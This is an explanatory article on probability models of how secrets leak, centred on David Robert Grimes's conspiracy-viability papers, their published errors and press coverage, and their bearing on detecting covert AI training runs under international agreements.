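# Mathematical models of how secrets leak, and whether their rates apply to a covert AI training run

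## How a constant chance of leaking per person becomes a forecast

Leak models give the probability that a secret comes out when N people share it for T years. In these models, each person has a small chance per year of giving the secret away, and the formula adds up those chances over everyone involved and all the years. Nineteenth-century insurance companies used the same mathematics to set profitable rates for insuring lives and ships, well before engineers applied it to machine parts, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering statistics handbook. The best-known application to secrets is David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), published in PLOS ONE.

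Grimes wanted such a forecast to judge conspiracy claims. Suppose someone claims that thousands of scientists have kept a hoax secret for decades. If that many people would almost certainly have given it away by now, the lack of exposure is evidence that there was no hoax.

Designers of international agreements on AI have a different use for the same arithmetic. Some proposed agreements would forbid or limit the training of very large AI models, and a party could cheat by training one in secret (a covert training run). Several proposals count on people inside the project to reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, presents whistleblowers as both a source of information and a deterrent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, some of them anonymous,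 for reporting secret AI projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, recommends whistleblower programs as a complement to other ways of finding hidden data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They note that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people and that large groups find it hard to collude without leaks, but they call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A leak model represents these two unknowns as the number of people who know the secret and each person's chance of leaking it.

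### Insiders, leaks and exposure

An insider is a person who knows enough about a secret program to expose it. A clerk who pays the program's invoices without knowing what they are for is not an insider, so adding more such clerks doesn't change the forecast. A leak is any release of secret information by an insider. Grimes counts both deliberate leaks, such as a whistleblower going to a newspaper, and accidental ones, such as an engineer leaving a file on the wrong server.

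Exposure happens when outsiders who matter learn of the program and believe it exists. For an agreement on AI, those outsiders would be the other governments, or an inspectorate acting for them. A leak may not lead to exposure, because a letter revealing the program may go unread or its readers may dismiss the writer as a crank.

The per-person leak rate, p, is the chance per year that one insider causes exposure, so it excludes leaks that don't expose the secret. If one insider in 200 leaked in a given year, and one leak in five convinced anybody, p would be 1 in 1,000.

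The hazard is the whole program's chance of exposure per unit of time at a given moment, provided the program is still secret. NIST compares the hazard to the reading on a speedometer. A car going 45 miles an hour may not cover 45 miles in the next hour, because the driver may brake. Similarly, a hazard of 10% a year describes the present moment and may change over the next year.

Person-years are the number of insiders multiplied by the years they hold the secret. A hundred insiders over five years make 500 person-years, and so do fifty insiders over ten.

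### From one silent year to a whole program

If an insider has probability p of causing exposure in a given year, the probability that she does not is 1 − p. If p is 1 in 1,000, that is 0.999.

To keep the secret for T years, she has to get through each year without leaking it. If the earlier years don't affect the later ones, the yearly probabilities multiply, and she keeps the secret for all T years with probability (1 − p)^T.

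The other insiders come in by the same rule. The secret survives only if all N of them get through all T years. For a system of independent parts that fails when any part fails, NIST's instruction is to multiply the survival probabilities of the parts together. Here each part is a person, each with survival probability (1 − p)^T, and the product over N people is

(1 − p)^(NT).

The exponent is the number of person-years. This already is a usable forecast, but one more step puts it in a handier form. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p (for p = 0.001 it is −0.0010005). The logarithm of the whole expression is therefore very nearly −NpT, and undoing the logarithm gives

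probability that the secret survives ≈ exp(−NpT),

where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Exposure is the only alternative to survival, so

probability of exposure ≈ 1 − exp(−NpT).

The same formula can also be derived from the hazard, which explains why it contains an exponential. Suppose each insider contributes a constant hazard p. The hazards of independent parts add up, a result set as an exercise in *Dynamic Models*, Auburn University's course notes on reliability, so the hazard of the whole program is Np. NIST gives the chance of failure by a given time as 1 − exp(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated up to then. Over T years, a constant hazard of Np accumulates to NpT, so the chance of a leak is 1 − exp(−NpT). This formula is exact because p is now a rate instead of the probability for one full year. At 1 in 1,000, the rate and the probability differ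 by about one part in two thousand, which is negligible for a single insider. The distinction matters for the whole program, because 2,000 insiders at that rate have a combined hazard of 2 per year, which is possible for a rate but not for a probability.

Grimes derived his formula from the Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently at a given rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. If leaks that expose the secret occur this way at a rate of Np per year, the average number in T years is NpT, and the probability of none is exp(−NpT). This is uncontroversial when the number of insiders is fixed. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment on the paper by nmrqip (2016), objects to Grimes's treatment of changing numbers but accepts his results for constant ones.

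### One hundred people for five years

Suppose 100 insiders know a secret for five years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year (p) of making a leak that exposes it. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of how often real insiders leak. Over the 500 person-years, the average number of exposing leaks is NpT = 0.5. The secret survives with probability exp(−0.5), about 0.61, so the chance of exposure is about 39%. Calculating survival as (1 − p)^(NT) instead gives a 39.36% chance of exposure, compared with 39.35% from the exponential.

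An expected half a leak gives a 39% chance of exposure, not 50%, because some programs would leak more than once. If leaks could continue after the first, then among a thousand such programs, on average 607 would have no exposing leak, 303 would have exactly one and 90 would have two or more. These programs would have 500 leaks in total, but only 393 would be exposed. Repeat leaks add to the expected number of leaks but not to the chance of exposure, so the chance is always the lower of the two.

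Doubling the people has the same effect as doubling the time, because the formula depends only on the product of N and T. Two hundred insiders for five years and 100 insiders for ten both make 1,000 person-years, and both give a leak probability of 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. This is less than double the 39% for 100 insiders over five years, because only programs that are still secret can be newly exposed. In the first group of 1,000 programs, 393 would be exposed in the first five years and 607 would still be secret. Over the next five years, 39% of those 607, or 239, would leak, bringing the total to 632. NIST's *Exponential*, the handbook's page on constant hazards, gives the same figure for a part with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, which has a 0.6321 chance of failing within 100 hours.

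With p held at 1 in 1,000, the forecast climbs as follows.

| Person-years | For example | Expected exposing leaks | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 people for six months | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 100 people for one year | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 100 people for five years | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 200 people for five years | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 600 people for five years | 3 | 95% |

At the top of the table, the chance of exposure is almost the same as the expected number of leaks, so people times years times p is a good approximation for small or brief programs. Further down, the chance levels off because most programs have already been exposed.

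The formula can also be solved for the time it takes to reach a given chance of exposure. That chance reaches 50% when NpT equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For 100 insiders at the same rate, this takes about seven years. Keeping the chance of exposure to 5% limits a project to about 51 person-years, which allows ten people about five years or 100 people a little over six months.

Changing p by some factor has the same effect on these figures as changing headcount by that factor. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the 100 people keeping a secret for five years would face a 4.9% chance of exposure; at 1 in 100, the chance would be above 99%. A planner can usually estimate headcount to within a factor of about two, and can easily work out the number of years. The per-person rate is much harder to estimate, and a tenfold error in it can turn a probable success into a near-certain failure.

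### The assumptions

The derivation relies on the following assumptions:

1. Every insider has the same rate p.
2. The rate stays constant for as long as the secret lasts.
3. Insiders act independently of one another.
4. One exposing leak is enough to end the secrecy.
5. Nobody outside the program discovers it by other means.

The assumptions differ a good deal in how much they matter. Assuming equal rates is mostly a convenience. The Auburn exercise allows each part of a system its own failure rate, and the rates still add up, so the sum of everybody's individual rates replaces Np. A forecaster who knows the average rate can keep the formula unchanged, even if a few insiders are far more likely to talk than the rest. The forecast becomes unreliable when nobody knows the average for the particular people who share the secret.

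A constant hazard is a strong assumption, because it means that a secret that has lasted thirty years is exactly as likely to come out in the next year as one that began this morning. Machines often behave differently. NIST describes a typical pattern, the "bathtub" curve, in which a product's failure rate starts high, drops within weeks or months to a long flat stretch, and rises again as the parts wear out. The exponential formula suits the flat stretch. It is an open question whether secrets have one, and it matters especially for short programs, which might end before any flat stretch began. If forecasters know how the rate changes over time, they can use a separate constant rate for each month and add up the hazard.

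We can multiply the insiders' individual probabilities of keeping the secret if their decisions to leak are independent. Insiders can know each other, as long as whatever sways one doesn't sway the rest at the same time. A shared grievance or a shared fear of the security office can break this condition. Imitators who come forward after a first successful leak don't affect the forecast, because the secret is already out.

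The formula assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret. Engineers call this a series system, one that fails as soon as any component fails. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* gives it as one model among several, including systems with spare parts that can lose a component and keep working. Grimes states explicitly that a leak from any conspirator is sufficient to expose the conspiracy. Because p here covers only leaks that outsiders believe, the definition of p already includes part of this assumption. The formula still assumes that leaks do not accumulate, so it cannot represent three doubtful reports that together convince everybody, though none would convince anybody alone.

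Grimes left out discovery by outsiders for simplicity and noted that including it could only make exposure more likely. The omission is large for a hidden data center, which could be discovered through satellite images, chip sales records or foreign intelligence work without help from anyone inside. A result of 39% is therefore the chance that the program's own people give it away, and the chance of exposure by any means is higher.

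## The 2016 Grimes model and its predictions

Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research at Oxford, wrote his 2016 paper to test four popular beliefs about science: that NASA faked the moon landings, that climate change is a hoax, that health authorities are covering up the dangers of vaccines, and that drug companies are suppressing a cure for cancer. He also wrote about science for the public, and people who held such beliefs often contacted him. According to the paper's press release, the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), their messages prompted him to ask whether such large conspiracies could last.

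Grimes did not want to dismiss conspiracy beliefs out of hand, because some conspiracies, such as Watergate, were real. So he assumed for the sake of argument that each hoax existed, estimated how many people it would take, and calculated how long they could have kept the secret.

### The published equations

Grimes uses L for the probability that the secret has come out by time t, N(t) for the number of insiders at that time, and φ for the expected number of exposing leaks per year. His first three equations are

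(1) L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

(2) φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t)

(3) L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − ψ^N(t))), where ψ = 1 − p.

Equation 1 is the Poisson result for a constant hazard. Equation 2 sets φ to the chance that at least one insider makes an exposing leak within a year, and equation 3 substitutes equation 2 into equation 1. For small groups, φ is almost equal to the simpler hazard Np. The two differ for groups of hundreds of thousands, because φ cannot exceed 1.

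The number of insiders depends on the kind of secret, and Grimes gives it three forms. A deception that needs constant upkeep, such as the continual falsification of climate data, has a constant staff:

(4) N(t) = N₀.

If the deception is a single event that needs no new recruits, the insiders gradually die off. For this case Grimes uses a Gompertz curve, a standard description of human mortality in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age:

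(5) N(t) = N₀ exp((α/β)(1 − e^(β(t + tₑ)))).

Here tₑ is the insiders' average age at the time of the event, α is 0.0001 and β is 0.085. With these values the risk of dying doubles about every eight years, from roughly 3 in 1,000 a year at age 40 to 9 in 100 at age 80, and half the group has died by 75. (As printed, the equation measures survival from birth, so a group of 40-year-olds starts about 3% below N₀. The slip is too small to matter.)

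Grimes's third case is a group that somebody is removing, with half of those remaining gone after each period t₂:

(6) N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / t₂.

Grimes rejects this case as unrealistic because killing conspirators would itself be a conspiracy, and the survivors would probably panic. To represent the panic, he lets p rise at the same rate as the group shrinks. The two exponentials then cancel and the hazard stays roughly constant, so a purge would not help the plotters keep the secret.

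Grimes compared the three forms by plotting L for 5,000 initial insiders with p at 5 in a million. With a constant group, the chance of exposure rises towards 1. With the mortality curve it peaks at 38% after 29 years and then declines, and with a group that halves every ten years it peaks at 12% after 14. The declines are impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. They come from a mistake that Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* five weeks after publication. The mistake doesn't affect groups of constant size, which his main predictions assume.

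### Forecasts for the four hoaxes

Grimes estimated p from three real programs that whistleblowers had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The PRISM estimate was the lowest, at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per year (about four in a million), and he used it for every prediction.

The forecast for a faked moon landing shows how the model works. NASA employment peaked at 411,000 in 1965. Multiplying this by p gives 1.68, and equation 2 then gives φ = 0.814. Grimes treats failure as imminent once the chance of exposure passes 95%, which happens when tφ reaches 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. Dividing 2.996 by 0.814 gives 3.68 years as the time to reach that threshold.

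The headcounts and the times to a 95% chance of exposure in the table below come from Grimes. The last column gives the time to a 50% chance, calculated with his formula.

| Alleged hoax | Assumed insiders | People | Years to 95% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | NASA at its peak | 411,000 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Climate change | Published climate scientists | 29,083 | 26.77 | 6.2 |
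| Climate change | The same, plus NASA and four scientific societies | 405,000 | 3.70 | 0.86 |
| Vaccine dangers | Staff of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO) | 22,000 | 34.78 | 8.1 |
| Vaccine dangers | The same, plus eight drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 | 0.73 |
| Cancer cure | Eight drug companies | 714,000 | 3.17 | 0.73 |

A faked moon landing might need no upkeep, so Grimes also ran the hoax with the mortality curve. The predicted time to exposure was again 3.68 years, because few people of working age die within four years.

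The forecasts depend heavily on who counts as an insider. The predicted lifespan of a climate hoax is seven times as long if only climate scientists are counted, and that of a vaccine cover-up is eleven times as long if drug companies are left out. All the forecasts of under four years are for conspiracies with more than 400,000 insiders.

### Why he counts whole organisations

Grimes uses such large headcounts for a reason specific to science. Scientists examine one another's data, so colleagues would soon catch forgers unless almost everyone in the field had joined them. He concedes that in a political or social conspiracy many employees might know nothing and so would not count towards N.

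Under this argument, outsiders who might discover a fraud count as insiders who must help to hide it. That is reasonable for the 29,083 published climate scientists. It is much less reasonable for the 120,000 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which covers every field and probably shares many members with the other groups on Grimes's list. It hardly applies to an engineer who built valves for a NASA rocket and could not have known whether anybody flew in it. It also does not apply to a hidden data center, which publishes no results for other scientists to check.

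Grimes calls his estimates conservative, meaning generous to the conspirators. He used the lowest of his three leak rates, although the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, is about 60 times greater. For the exposed programs he took the largest plausible headcounts and the longest plausible durations, both of which lower p. He also calls his headcounts for the alleged hoaxes conservative, since a vaccine cover-up, for example, would involve far more people than he included. These headcounts are generous only if everyone he counted would have to know the secret. If some would not, he has overcounted the participants, which makes the predicted exposure earlier and so works against the conspirators.

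Grimes plotted curves for 5,000 insiders, varying the leak rate p over two orders of magnitude. The time such a group takes to reach a 95% chance of exposure falls from about 148 years at his lowest rate to a little over four years at his highest.

### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes also calculated how many people could keep a secret for a given time with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The limit is 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten, 628 for twenty, 251 for fifty and 125 for a century. (His table lists 2,531 for five years, but his formula gives 2,521, the figure in his text.) In each case, the number of people multiplied by the number of years is roughly 12,500 person-years.

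Grimes overstates these results in his summary. He writes in the abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", and later that a plot must involve fewer than 1,000 people to last more than ten years. By his formula, 1,000 insiders stay under the 5% limit for about twelve and a half years. They reach an even chance of exposure after about 170 years, and a 95% chance after more than 700.

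The discrepancy arises because Grimes counts the four hoaxes as failed once exposure is 95% likely, but limits the size of groups using a 5% chance of exposure. The 5% standard suits a plotter who must avoid being found out, while a sceptic who wants to infer from silence that there was never a plot needs something like 95%. By the sceptic's standard, the paper rules out long-lived hoaxes by hundreds of thousands of people, but provides almost no evidence against a plot by one thousand.

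Under an agreement on AI, a modest chance of leaks could deter a government that is considering cheating, because it might refuse to run even a 5% risk. But a government that relies on leaks to reveal cheating would want the chance to be high.

### The limits he admits

Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed conspiracies may bias p upwards, since insiders in programs that were never exposed may have been better at keeping quiet. He thinks his other choices, which favor the conspirators, probably outweigh this bias, because even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out rapidly. But Watergate was itself exposed, so it can't show how common unexposed conspiracies are.

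Grimes describes his headcounts as order-of-magnitude estimates at best. He expects p to vary markedly between conspiracies, depending on how deeply the participants are invested, though even devoted insiders can give a secret away by accident. He doesn't model changes in p over time because he lacks the data, but he shows where a changing rate would enter the equations. He thinks conspiracies that stay secret probably do so more because they have few members than because their members are unusually discreet.

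The model also leaves out the insiders' motives and how they influence one another. Grimes suggests that agent-based models, which simulate each person separately with their own traits and rules for responding to others, might do better. Psychological data could inform the traits. Such a model could include an insider who talks because a colleague has been punished, or who stays silent because everyone else has, but it would need far more data than three exposed programs can provide.

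### The 2021 paper on COVID-19

In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied an expanded version of the model to three claims: that the virus was a hoax or deliberately created, that the pandemic was a pretext for mass vaccination, and that 5G phone signals caused the disease. Such beliefs were widespread. In one survey he cites, 25% of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that somebody had planned COVID-19.

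The expanded model adds up the hazard over time, so it can handle a changing number of insiders. It measures time in weeks, so the per-person leak rate of four in a million per year becomes 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ per week (dividing by 52).

The number of insiders now grows, because more scientists began studying the virus every week and a hoax would have to recruit them all. Grimes estimated their number from LitCovid, a database of COVID-19 research papers, by assuming that each paper brought in three new authors. The cumulative total closely followed a power law, 383 × t^1.714, where t is the number of weeks. That gives roughly 335,000 researchers after one year, plus the fixed staff of any organisations involved in the hoax. He counted 52,765 people in 20 public health bodies, 886,640 in 14 drug companies and 2,125,673 in 10 telecoms companies.

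He then calculated the number of weeks until the chance of exposure reached 50%, 75% and 95%:

| Assumed insiders | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health bodies | 171 | 342 | 740 |
| Public health bodies and researchers | 50 | 71 | 97 |
| Drug companies | 11 | 21 | 45 |
| Drug companies and public health bodies | 10 | 20 | 43 |
| Drug companies, public health bodies and researchers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
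| Telecoms companies | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| All of the above | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The growth in researchers matters most for the smallest conspiracy. Public health staff alone would take 740 weeks, about 14 years, to reach a 95% chance of exposure, but adding the researchers cuts this to under two years. The drug companies' time is 45 weeks, compared with the 3.17 years that Grimes gave in 2016 for a slightly smaller group of drug company employees. The leak rate is almost the same in both papers. Most of the gap arises because equation 2 caps the hazard at 1 per unit of time, and the unit has changed from a year to a week.

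Grimes responds in the 2021 paper to the objection that organisers might compartmentalise a plot, so that only a few employees know of it. He says this "fails utterly" for a medical hoax because outside scientists check and repeat one another's work. That is a good reply for virologists, but it doesn't justify counting two million telecoms employees, most of whom never see a study of radiation or viruses.

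The other objection is that only a handful of people would need to know about an engineered virus. Grimes points out that the genome was public by 10 January 2020 and has no signs of tampering. If there had been signs, every researcher who examined the genome would also have had to keep quiet.

Grimes checked how much the results depend on his estimates by varying p over two orders of magnitude and the number of insiders from 25,000 to one million. A conspiracy lasted for an appreciable time only when both were small. Even 25,000 insiders is far more than the hundreds of people whom Baker and colleagues associate with large-scale AI development.

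### How the press and the university presented the result

The University of Oxford's press release on the 2016 paper did not mention that its figures were based on 95% and 5% chances of exposure. The university said that a moon hoax would be exposed in 3 years 8 months and that a five-year plot could involve at most 2,521 people. It also said that a cover-up of a single event was "likely to be blown" with more than 650 accomplices, although Grimes had put the chance of exposure at that size at 5%. He later corrected the 650 to 1,328 people over ten years.

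Without the probabilities, the figures are easy to mistake for deadlines, as some journalists did. The Independent's *Faked Moon landing would have been exposed in four years, scientist concludes* said that a plot by more than 2,521 people could stay secret for no longer than five years. Grimes's formula gives a plot of that size a 95% chance of lasting five years and an even chance of lasting about 68 years. PBS's *Math Says There's No Way These Conspiracy Theories Are Real* said that a moon hoax would have been exposed in 1973. Mother Jones' *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb* (2016) counted from the climatologist James Hansen's 1988 testimony to Congress and concluded that a broad climate fraud would have come out by 1992.

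Some coverage was more careful. Grist reported the times for the small groups as well as the large ones and warned that both the headcounts and the model's basis in three programs were uncertain. Grimes told Barajas (2016), in *How many people does it take to keep a conspiracy alive?*, that "on a small scale, conspiracies always exist." In The Christian Science Monitor's *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?*, he calls converting committed believers "difficult to impossible".

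The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a different misunderstanding. In *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, he quoted a summary according to which Grimes had run his model against two actual conspiracies, PRISM and Tuskegee. But Grimes had used those two programs to estimate p, so they could not also serve as independent evidence for the model. Ten days later Schneier added a link to an essay that he said debunks the research.

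Other sceptics also objected quickly. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* told sceptics who had shared the story to delete their posts. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, criticised both the mathematics and the data. Robbins also reported that a speaker on BBC Radio 4's *Thought for the Day* had cited the paper as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, arguing that if so many witnesses had been lying, somebody would have confessed.

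The journal's editors stood by the paper. In the comment thread that nmrqip had started, the handling editor, Chris Bauch, argued that three estimates of p were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. The economist Richard Tol replied that the paper's only new contribution was its data, that three cases were too few to support any conclusion, and that it had been a mistake to promote such a minor contribution in the popular media.

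A 2019 survey of research on conspiracy theories by Karen Douglas and colleagues cites Grimes's paper and three other works for the statement that conspiracies "tend to fail". In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) found that only Grimes's paper, of the four, contains a real attempt to establish this, and he judged that the attempt does not succeed.

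## Two errors in the formula and what they change

Grimes made two mistakes when he turned the Poisson process into a formula for a group of people. One distorts the forecast for any group that shrinks or grows, and he corrected it in March 2016. The other limits how fast a secret can come out in the model, however many people know it. This second mistake remains in the correction and in the 2021 paper on COVID-19, and it has the larger effect on his main predictions. Without it, the formula predicts that a faked moon landing would reach a 95% chance of exposure after 1.78 years instead of 3.68.

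### Why the published curves fall

The exponent in 1 − exp(−tφ) stands for the hazard accumulated so far, which is φ times t only while φ is constant. When the number of insiders changes, φ changes too, and the accumulated hazard becomes an integral, which adds up φ(s) over every moment s from the start to time t:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds).

Grimes took the hazard at time t and multiplied it by t, as if it had been at that level all along. Robbins, who wrote a small simulation to test the model, worked out how this affects the published curves. If a group of 5,000 insiders halves every decade, 2,500 remain after ten years, and the curve at that point gives the chance of exposure for a group that had 2,500 members from the beginning.

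Grimes's method counts person-years by multiplying the number of people left by the years elapsed. For a group of 5,000 that halves every ten years, this gives 2,500 × 10 = 25,000 person-years after ten years, 1,250 × 20 = 25,000 after twenty, and only about 12,500 after forty. But the true total cannot fall, because earlier person-years still count. The correct count is the area under the curve of the group's size, which in this case is 72,135 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)), where 72,135 is 5,000 times the ten-year half-life divided by ln 2. The table applies the usual exponential to each count, with p at 5 in a million.

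| Years | Insiders left | Person-years, 2016 method | Person-years, correct | Chance of exposure, 2016 method | Chance of exposure, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 36,100 | 11.8% | 16.5% |
| 14.4 | 1,839 | 26,500 | 45,600 | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 1,250 | 25,000 | 54,100 | 11.8% | 23.7% |
| 40 | 313 | 12,500 | 67,600 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 490 | 72,100 | 0.2% | 30.3% |

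The published chance of a leak peaks at 12% after 14 years because the remaining headcount multiplied by the elapsed time is largest then. The correct chance at that point is about 20%, and it keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards about 30%. Roughly 70% of such secrets would therefore never leak before everyone who kept them had died.

Among 1,000 programs of this kind, the published curve gives 124 exposed after 14 years but only 61 after 40, which is impossible because an exposed program can't become secret again. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel, reports that its writer first suspected Grimes had mixed up two formulas while drawing the graph, then recalculated it and found that the formula itself goes down. The writer guesses that a correct version would be far more complicated, but for the halving case it is the one-line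 expression above.

The same correction raises the estimated chance of a leak when conspirators die of old age. Grimes calculated that this chance peaked at 38% after 29 years. Adding up the hazard year by year gives about 46% at 29 years and about 56% once everyone has died. Even these figures may be too low, since Robbins doubted that death ends the risk, because lost papers often turn up in attics.

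### The exchange in the journal's comments

Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip, raised the objection on the journal's website on 29 January 2016, three days after the paper came out. He credited Adam Jacobs with spotting the flaw. Jones explained that if you plot the fraction of patients still alive, a curve like Grimes's means that dead patients eventually come back to life.

In his reply, Grimes accepted that a group of changing size needs a Poisson process with a changing rate, but said his results and conclusions had used a group of constant size. He promised to look into the problem. Bauch, the handling editor, agreed two days later and wrote that the corrected curves would be higher and never fall, so the conclusions should still hold.

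Robbins saw the fact that they survived as a sign of trouble. None of the four alleged hoaxes lasts long enough in the model for many conspirators to die, so Grimes's examples never tested the parts of the model that deal with deaths. Robbins compared this to a law of gravity on which everything falls to the ground within two seconds, tested only from heights of up to one metre. Without those parts, he argued, the model is just a standard probability curve using a number drawn from three cases.

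Richard Tol argued that even a correct version of those parts would not have been new, since the statistician David Cox had published survival models with time-varying probabilities in 1972. Jones added that Poisson had dealt with the constant case in the 1830s. Jones was more troubled by the peer review, because a falling cumulative curve implies negative probabilities, and Grimes had openly plotted the falling curves and discussed what they meant.

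In his last reply, on 4 February, Bauch defended the paper as a new application of old mathematics. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had applied a Poisson process to conspiracy beliefs before, and that Poisson "cannot have applied his model to Moon Landing or Climate Change conspiracy ideation." He repeated that the conclusions rested on the constant case, and said that the error "necessarily renders the analysis conservative" because it makes exposure look less likely than it is.

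Bauch was right about the conclusions, as far as this error goes. But the error understates the chance of exposure only for groups that shrink. In a growing group, the latest headcount is the largest, so applying it to all the earlier years makes exposure look more likely than it is. A project that hires steadily from nobody to 100 people over a year accumulates 50 person-years, but the 2016 method would count 100 and so double the expected number of leaks. It would also overstate the risk for a covert training run that recruits as it goes.

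### The March 2016 correction

Grimes put the integral into his equations in the correction of 1 March 2016. He dropped the equation for the curve's peak, because the corrected curve has no peak, and redrew two graphs. He also rewrote one sentence, about a single event whose conspirators gradually die. The original paper had put the chance of exposure above 5% "at around 650 participants". The correction puts it above 5% "within 10 years at around 1328 participants".

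Read side by side, the two sentences suggest that correcting the mistake doubled the number of people who can keep a secret, although the same correction states that exposure is more likely than the paper had suggested. The difference comes from the words "within 10 years". The figure of 650 had no time limit and referred to the highest point of the faulty curve, nearly three decades after the event. Using the same mortality curve and the same p, the two methods compare as follows:

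| Largest group that stays under a 5% chance of exposure | 2016 method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | about 1,360 | about 1,330 |
| With no time limit | about 650 | about 380 |

The mistake hardly matters over ten years, because few people in their forties die in that time, but over a lifetime it overstated the size of a safe conspiracy by about 70%.

### A hazard that cannot exceed one per year

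The correction left the hazard unchanged at 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability of at least one exposing leak within a year. But Grimes defines φ as the average number of such leaks, which is Np for N insiders and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

His figures for the moon landing show the inconsistency. With 411,000 insiders and p at 4.09 in a million, the chance that at least one of them exposes the secret within a year is 81%. One leak is enough in this model, so the chance of exposure after one year should also be 81%. But the formula puts 0.81 back into the exponential as if it were a rate, which gives 56%. It discounts for repeat leaks twice, once when it turns Np into a probability and again when it turns that probability into a forecast.

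Grimes's formula therefore caps the chance of exposure after t years at 1 − exp(−t), however large N is. The chance cannot reach 50% before ln 2 years (about 8.3 months) or 95% before ln 20 years (about 3.0 years). If all eight billion people on Earth were in on a secret, they would make about 33,000 exposing leaks a year at Grimes's rate. That is enough for a 95% chance of exposure within an hour, but his formula gives about three years.

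This is why his four forecasts for the largest groups lie so close together, between 3.15 and 3.70 years, although the groups range from 405,000 people to 736,000. All four are pressed up against the limit. Replacing the hazard with Np, and keeping his p and his headcounts, separates them:

| Alleged hoax | People | Exposing leaks per year (Np) | φ in the 2016 formula | Years to 95%, published | Years to 95% with Np |
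|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 411,000 | 1.68 | 0.81 | 3.68 | 1.78 |
| Climate change, scientists only | 29,083 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 26.77 | 25.2 |
| Climate change, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 3.70 | 1.81 |
| Vaccine dangers, CDC and WHO only | 22,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 34.78 | 33.3 |
| Vaccine dangers, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.01 | 0.95 | 3.15 | 1.00 |
| Cancer cure | 714,000 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 3.17 | 1.03 |

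The times for the two smaller groups barely change. For the large groups, they fall to a half or a third of their previous values, which strengthens Grimes's case against the hoaxes. Bauch told the critics that the constant case "correctly uses the homogeneous Poisson process model." That is the right model for this case, but Grimes used the wrong rate in it.

Kloptdatwel raised this in a note added to its article on the evening of 31 January 2016, though nobody in the comment thread did. The note gives the exponent for a constant group as N times the individual leak rate times t, and explains that Grimes's version works for his three real programs only because the leak rate is so low. For the cancer cure, with its 714,000 employees, the correct formula would predict exposure much sooner. A reader's comment under the article points out that Grimes's formula implies a minimum time to exposure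 whatever the size of the group. The comment puts the minimum for a 50% chance at about four months, but it is ln 2 years, which is more than eight months. After the journal published the correction, another comment called the correction wrong too, for the same reason.

The faulty hazard also affects the estimate of p. Grimes assumed that each of his three exposed programs had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved his formula for p. Solving 1 − exp(−NpT) = 0.5 instead gives 3.85 in a million for the PRISM program, about 6% below his 4.09. With that rate, the corrected forecast is 1.89 years for the moon landing and 1.09 for the cancer cure, so the gap between the published and corrected forecasts remains.

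The problem is worse than a 6% error for a program that is exposed quickly. Grimes's formula cannot reach 50% in under 8.3 months, so his equation for p has no solution for any secret that lasted less than that. His method therefore can't be used on programs exposed within their first few months, which would be the most informative cases for a short secret.

### The answer depends on the unit of time

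The limit of one exposing leak per year comes from measuring time in years and has no basis in how people behave. If Grimes had worked in months, the limit would have been one per month, and a secret could have come out twelve times as fast.

The weekly formula that Grimes used in 2021 raised the limit to one exposing leak per week. It gave a 50% chance that a secret kept by 886,640 drug company employees would be exposed within 11 weeks. The yearly formula of 2016 gives 37 weeks for the same people and the same leak rate. The next table extends the comparison to other units of time.

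| Unit of time in the formula | Weeks to 50% | Weeks to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 360 | 1,558 |
| Year (as in 2016) | 37 | 160 |
| Month | 11.7 | 50.7 |
| Week (as in 2021) | 10.5 | 45.5 |
| Day | 10.2 | 44.2 |
| Hazard of Np, any unit | 10.2 | 43.9 |

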